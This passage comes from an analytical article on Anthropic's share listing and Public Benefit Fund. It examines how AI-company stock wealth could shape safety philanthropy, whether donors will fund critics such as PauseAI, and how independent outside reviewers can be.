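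Short delays seem less harmful. On 30 November Anthropic's shares opened about 5% higher, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late so that it could strengthen security and alignment. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* also mentions a wider recovery in AI shares that day and expected buying by index funds. Investors evidently didn't panic over a six-week delay, but this is weak evidence of how they would react to a two-year halt.

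A market crash could reduce research budgets without slowing AI much. Investors might decide that AI companies will never earn enough to justify their share prices, while the companies keep developing more powerful systems with money they have already raised. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, so it could keep paying its own safety researchers for some time. Outside charities that relied on gifts of shares would have much less protection.

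Funding from two AI companies instead of one would not help much in a crash. On the evening of 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below its target. Although OpenAI is Anthropic's closest rival, Anthropic's shares fell too, and by early morning they were 3% below their record close, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report. Investors may treat bad news about one AI company as bad news about all of them. A general crash could also reduce what Moskovitz and Tallinn can give.

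A fall in Anthropic's share price would also reduce the gifts of thousands of employees at once. Between the low of 25 November and the high of 3 December, the value of the shares promised to the Public Benefit Fund rose by about $41 billion, some 22 times the expected philanthropic commitments to AI safety for 2026. The fund could safely commit much more if it sold shares early and held enough cash for several years of grants. Anthropic has not yet said whether the fund will do this.

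### Whether donors will fund critics of their own companies

A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares has a reason not to fund a campaign to halt AI development, since its success could make the donor much poorer. The reason can also be altruistic. Someone who plans to give $10 million of shares to malaria charities may sincerely believe that more people would die if the campaign halved the share price.

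Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal alone is weak evidence of that motive, because funders turn down most applicants and Coefficient Giving may consider her campaign ineffective. The accusation is also hard to disprove, since a funder can nearly always find an ordinary reason to reject a critic.

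Other grants count against a simple version of her claim. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic and still gave to the related group PauseAI Global. Tallinn's fund has also supported MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. These grants were small for donors of their size, but they show that owning AI shares does not always stop someone from funding opponents of the industry.

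Some employees have also publicly opposed their companies' financial interests. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow the companies down, according to Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026). Signing a statement requires less sacrifice than funding a campaign that might succeed, so it is only modest evidence of how these people will give. In a year or two, if enough of them publish their grants, researchers could run a better test by comparing how often donors with and without AI shares support groups that want strict regulation or a halt.

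Organisations that check AI companies' safety claims face a more immediate conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits best able to do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no shares in the company could still worry about losing donations from people whose work it had criticised.

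Karnofsky, the former co-head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The press coverage is also connected to the same donors. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses, and Kaufman has given money to Transformer's publisher.

Anthropic and some of its investors have adopted a few safeguards. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the amount the non-profit can give still depends on Anthropic's share price. Anthropic says that nobody may use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Depending on how Anthropic defines lobbying, this rule could also exclude campaigners for stricter AI laws from funding.

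Independent control would do more to protect critics. A donor can sell the shares, give the cash to a foundation that the company doesn't control and let other people choose the grants. Reviewers could get money from governments, or from a pooled fund that hides which donor paid for which report. The Public Benefit Fund is far from independent, because Anthropic owns it. Anthropic's founders also hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on key company matters, including the election of some directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They could therefore have a large say in how the fund behaves, as well as controlling their own donations.

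The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business and is supposed to put safety ahead of profit, but nearly all its wealth is in that business. If the foundation made OpenAI delay a product, it might reduce its own budget.

### Critics and the companies' answers

In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the left-leaning columnist Michael Hiltzik objects that ordinary shareholders will have no voice in Anthropic and must trust seven founders to do the right thing for humanity. He notes that the company uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times in its prospectus but also warns that it may fail to achieve that purpose. Anthropic declined to answer him, citing the rules on what it could say before the listing. In a draft of the prospectus, it defends the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission"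 and warns investors that the founders may put the mission ahead of profit.

Some safety advocates think the founders have already abandoned that mission. An open letter published the week of the listing called it a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. On the first day of trading, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon joined a protest outside the company's headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI systems. The prospectus will not reassure them much. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

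The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, suggested giving the shares directly to the public instead of putting them in a fund. Anthropic had already said it might distribute money directly to particular groups of people. At the December price, dividing the fund among everyone in the United States would give each person about $300 and leave nothing for research that benefits everyone but that few people would pay for themselves.

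In its broader defence, Anthropic says giving has always been part of its plan. Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) that the founders see philanthropy as part of how the company should operate, and that she hopes others will learn from its programmes. The company has promised a report on its public benefit and more details of how the fund will work. Until it publishes them, outsiders can judge the fund only by its size and its first few commitments.

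Pirate Wires raises a concern from the right about where the money will go. It describes effective altruism as a movement that asks Americans to care less about America, and predicts that a few grantmakers, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, will soon become very powerful. The complaint about America reflects a disagreement over values, since effective altruists do argue that foreigners' lives matter as much as Americans'. The prediction about power resembles the criticism of the field by Cremer and Kemp, whose politics are very different.

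Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that his organisation might grow a lot but that he did not expect it "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". He sees plenty of room for others, and the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project already advise donors interested in AI safety. But Coefficient Giving has the largest specialist staff and invites anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. Newly rich employees with little time to study grants may find joining those funds the easiest option. If they do, the field would have many more donors, but the same few people would still choose most of the projects.
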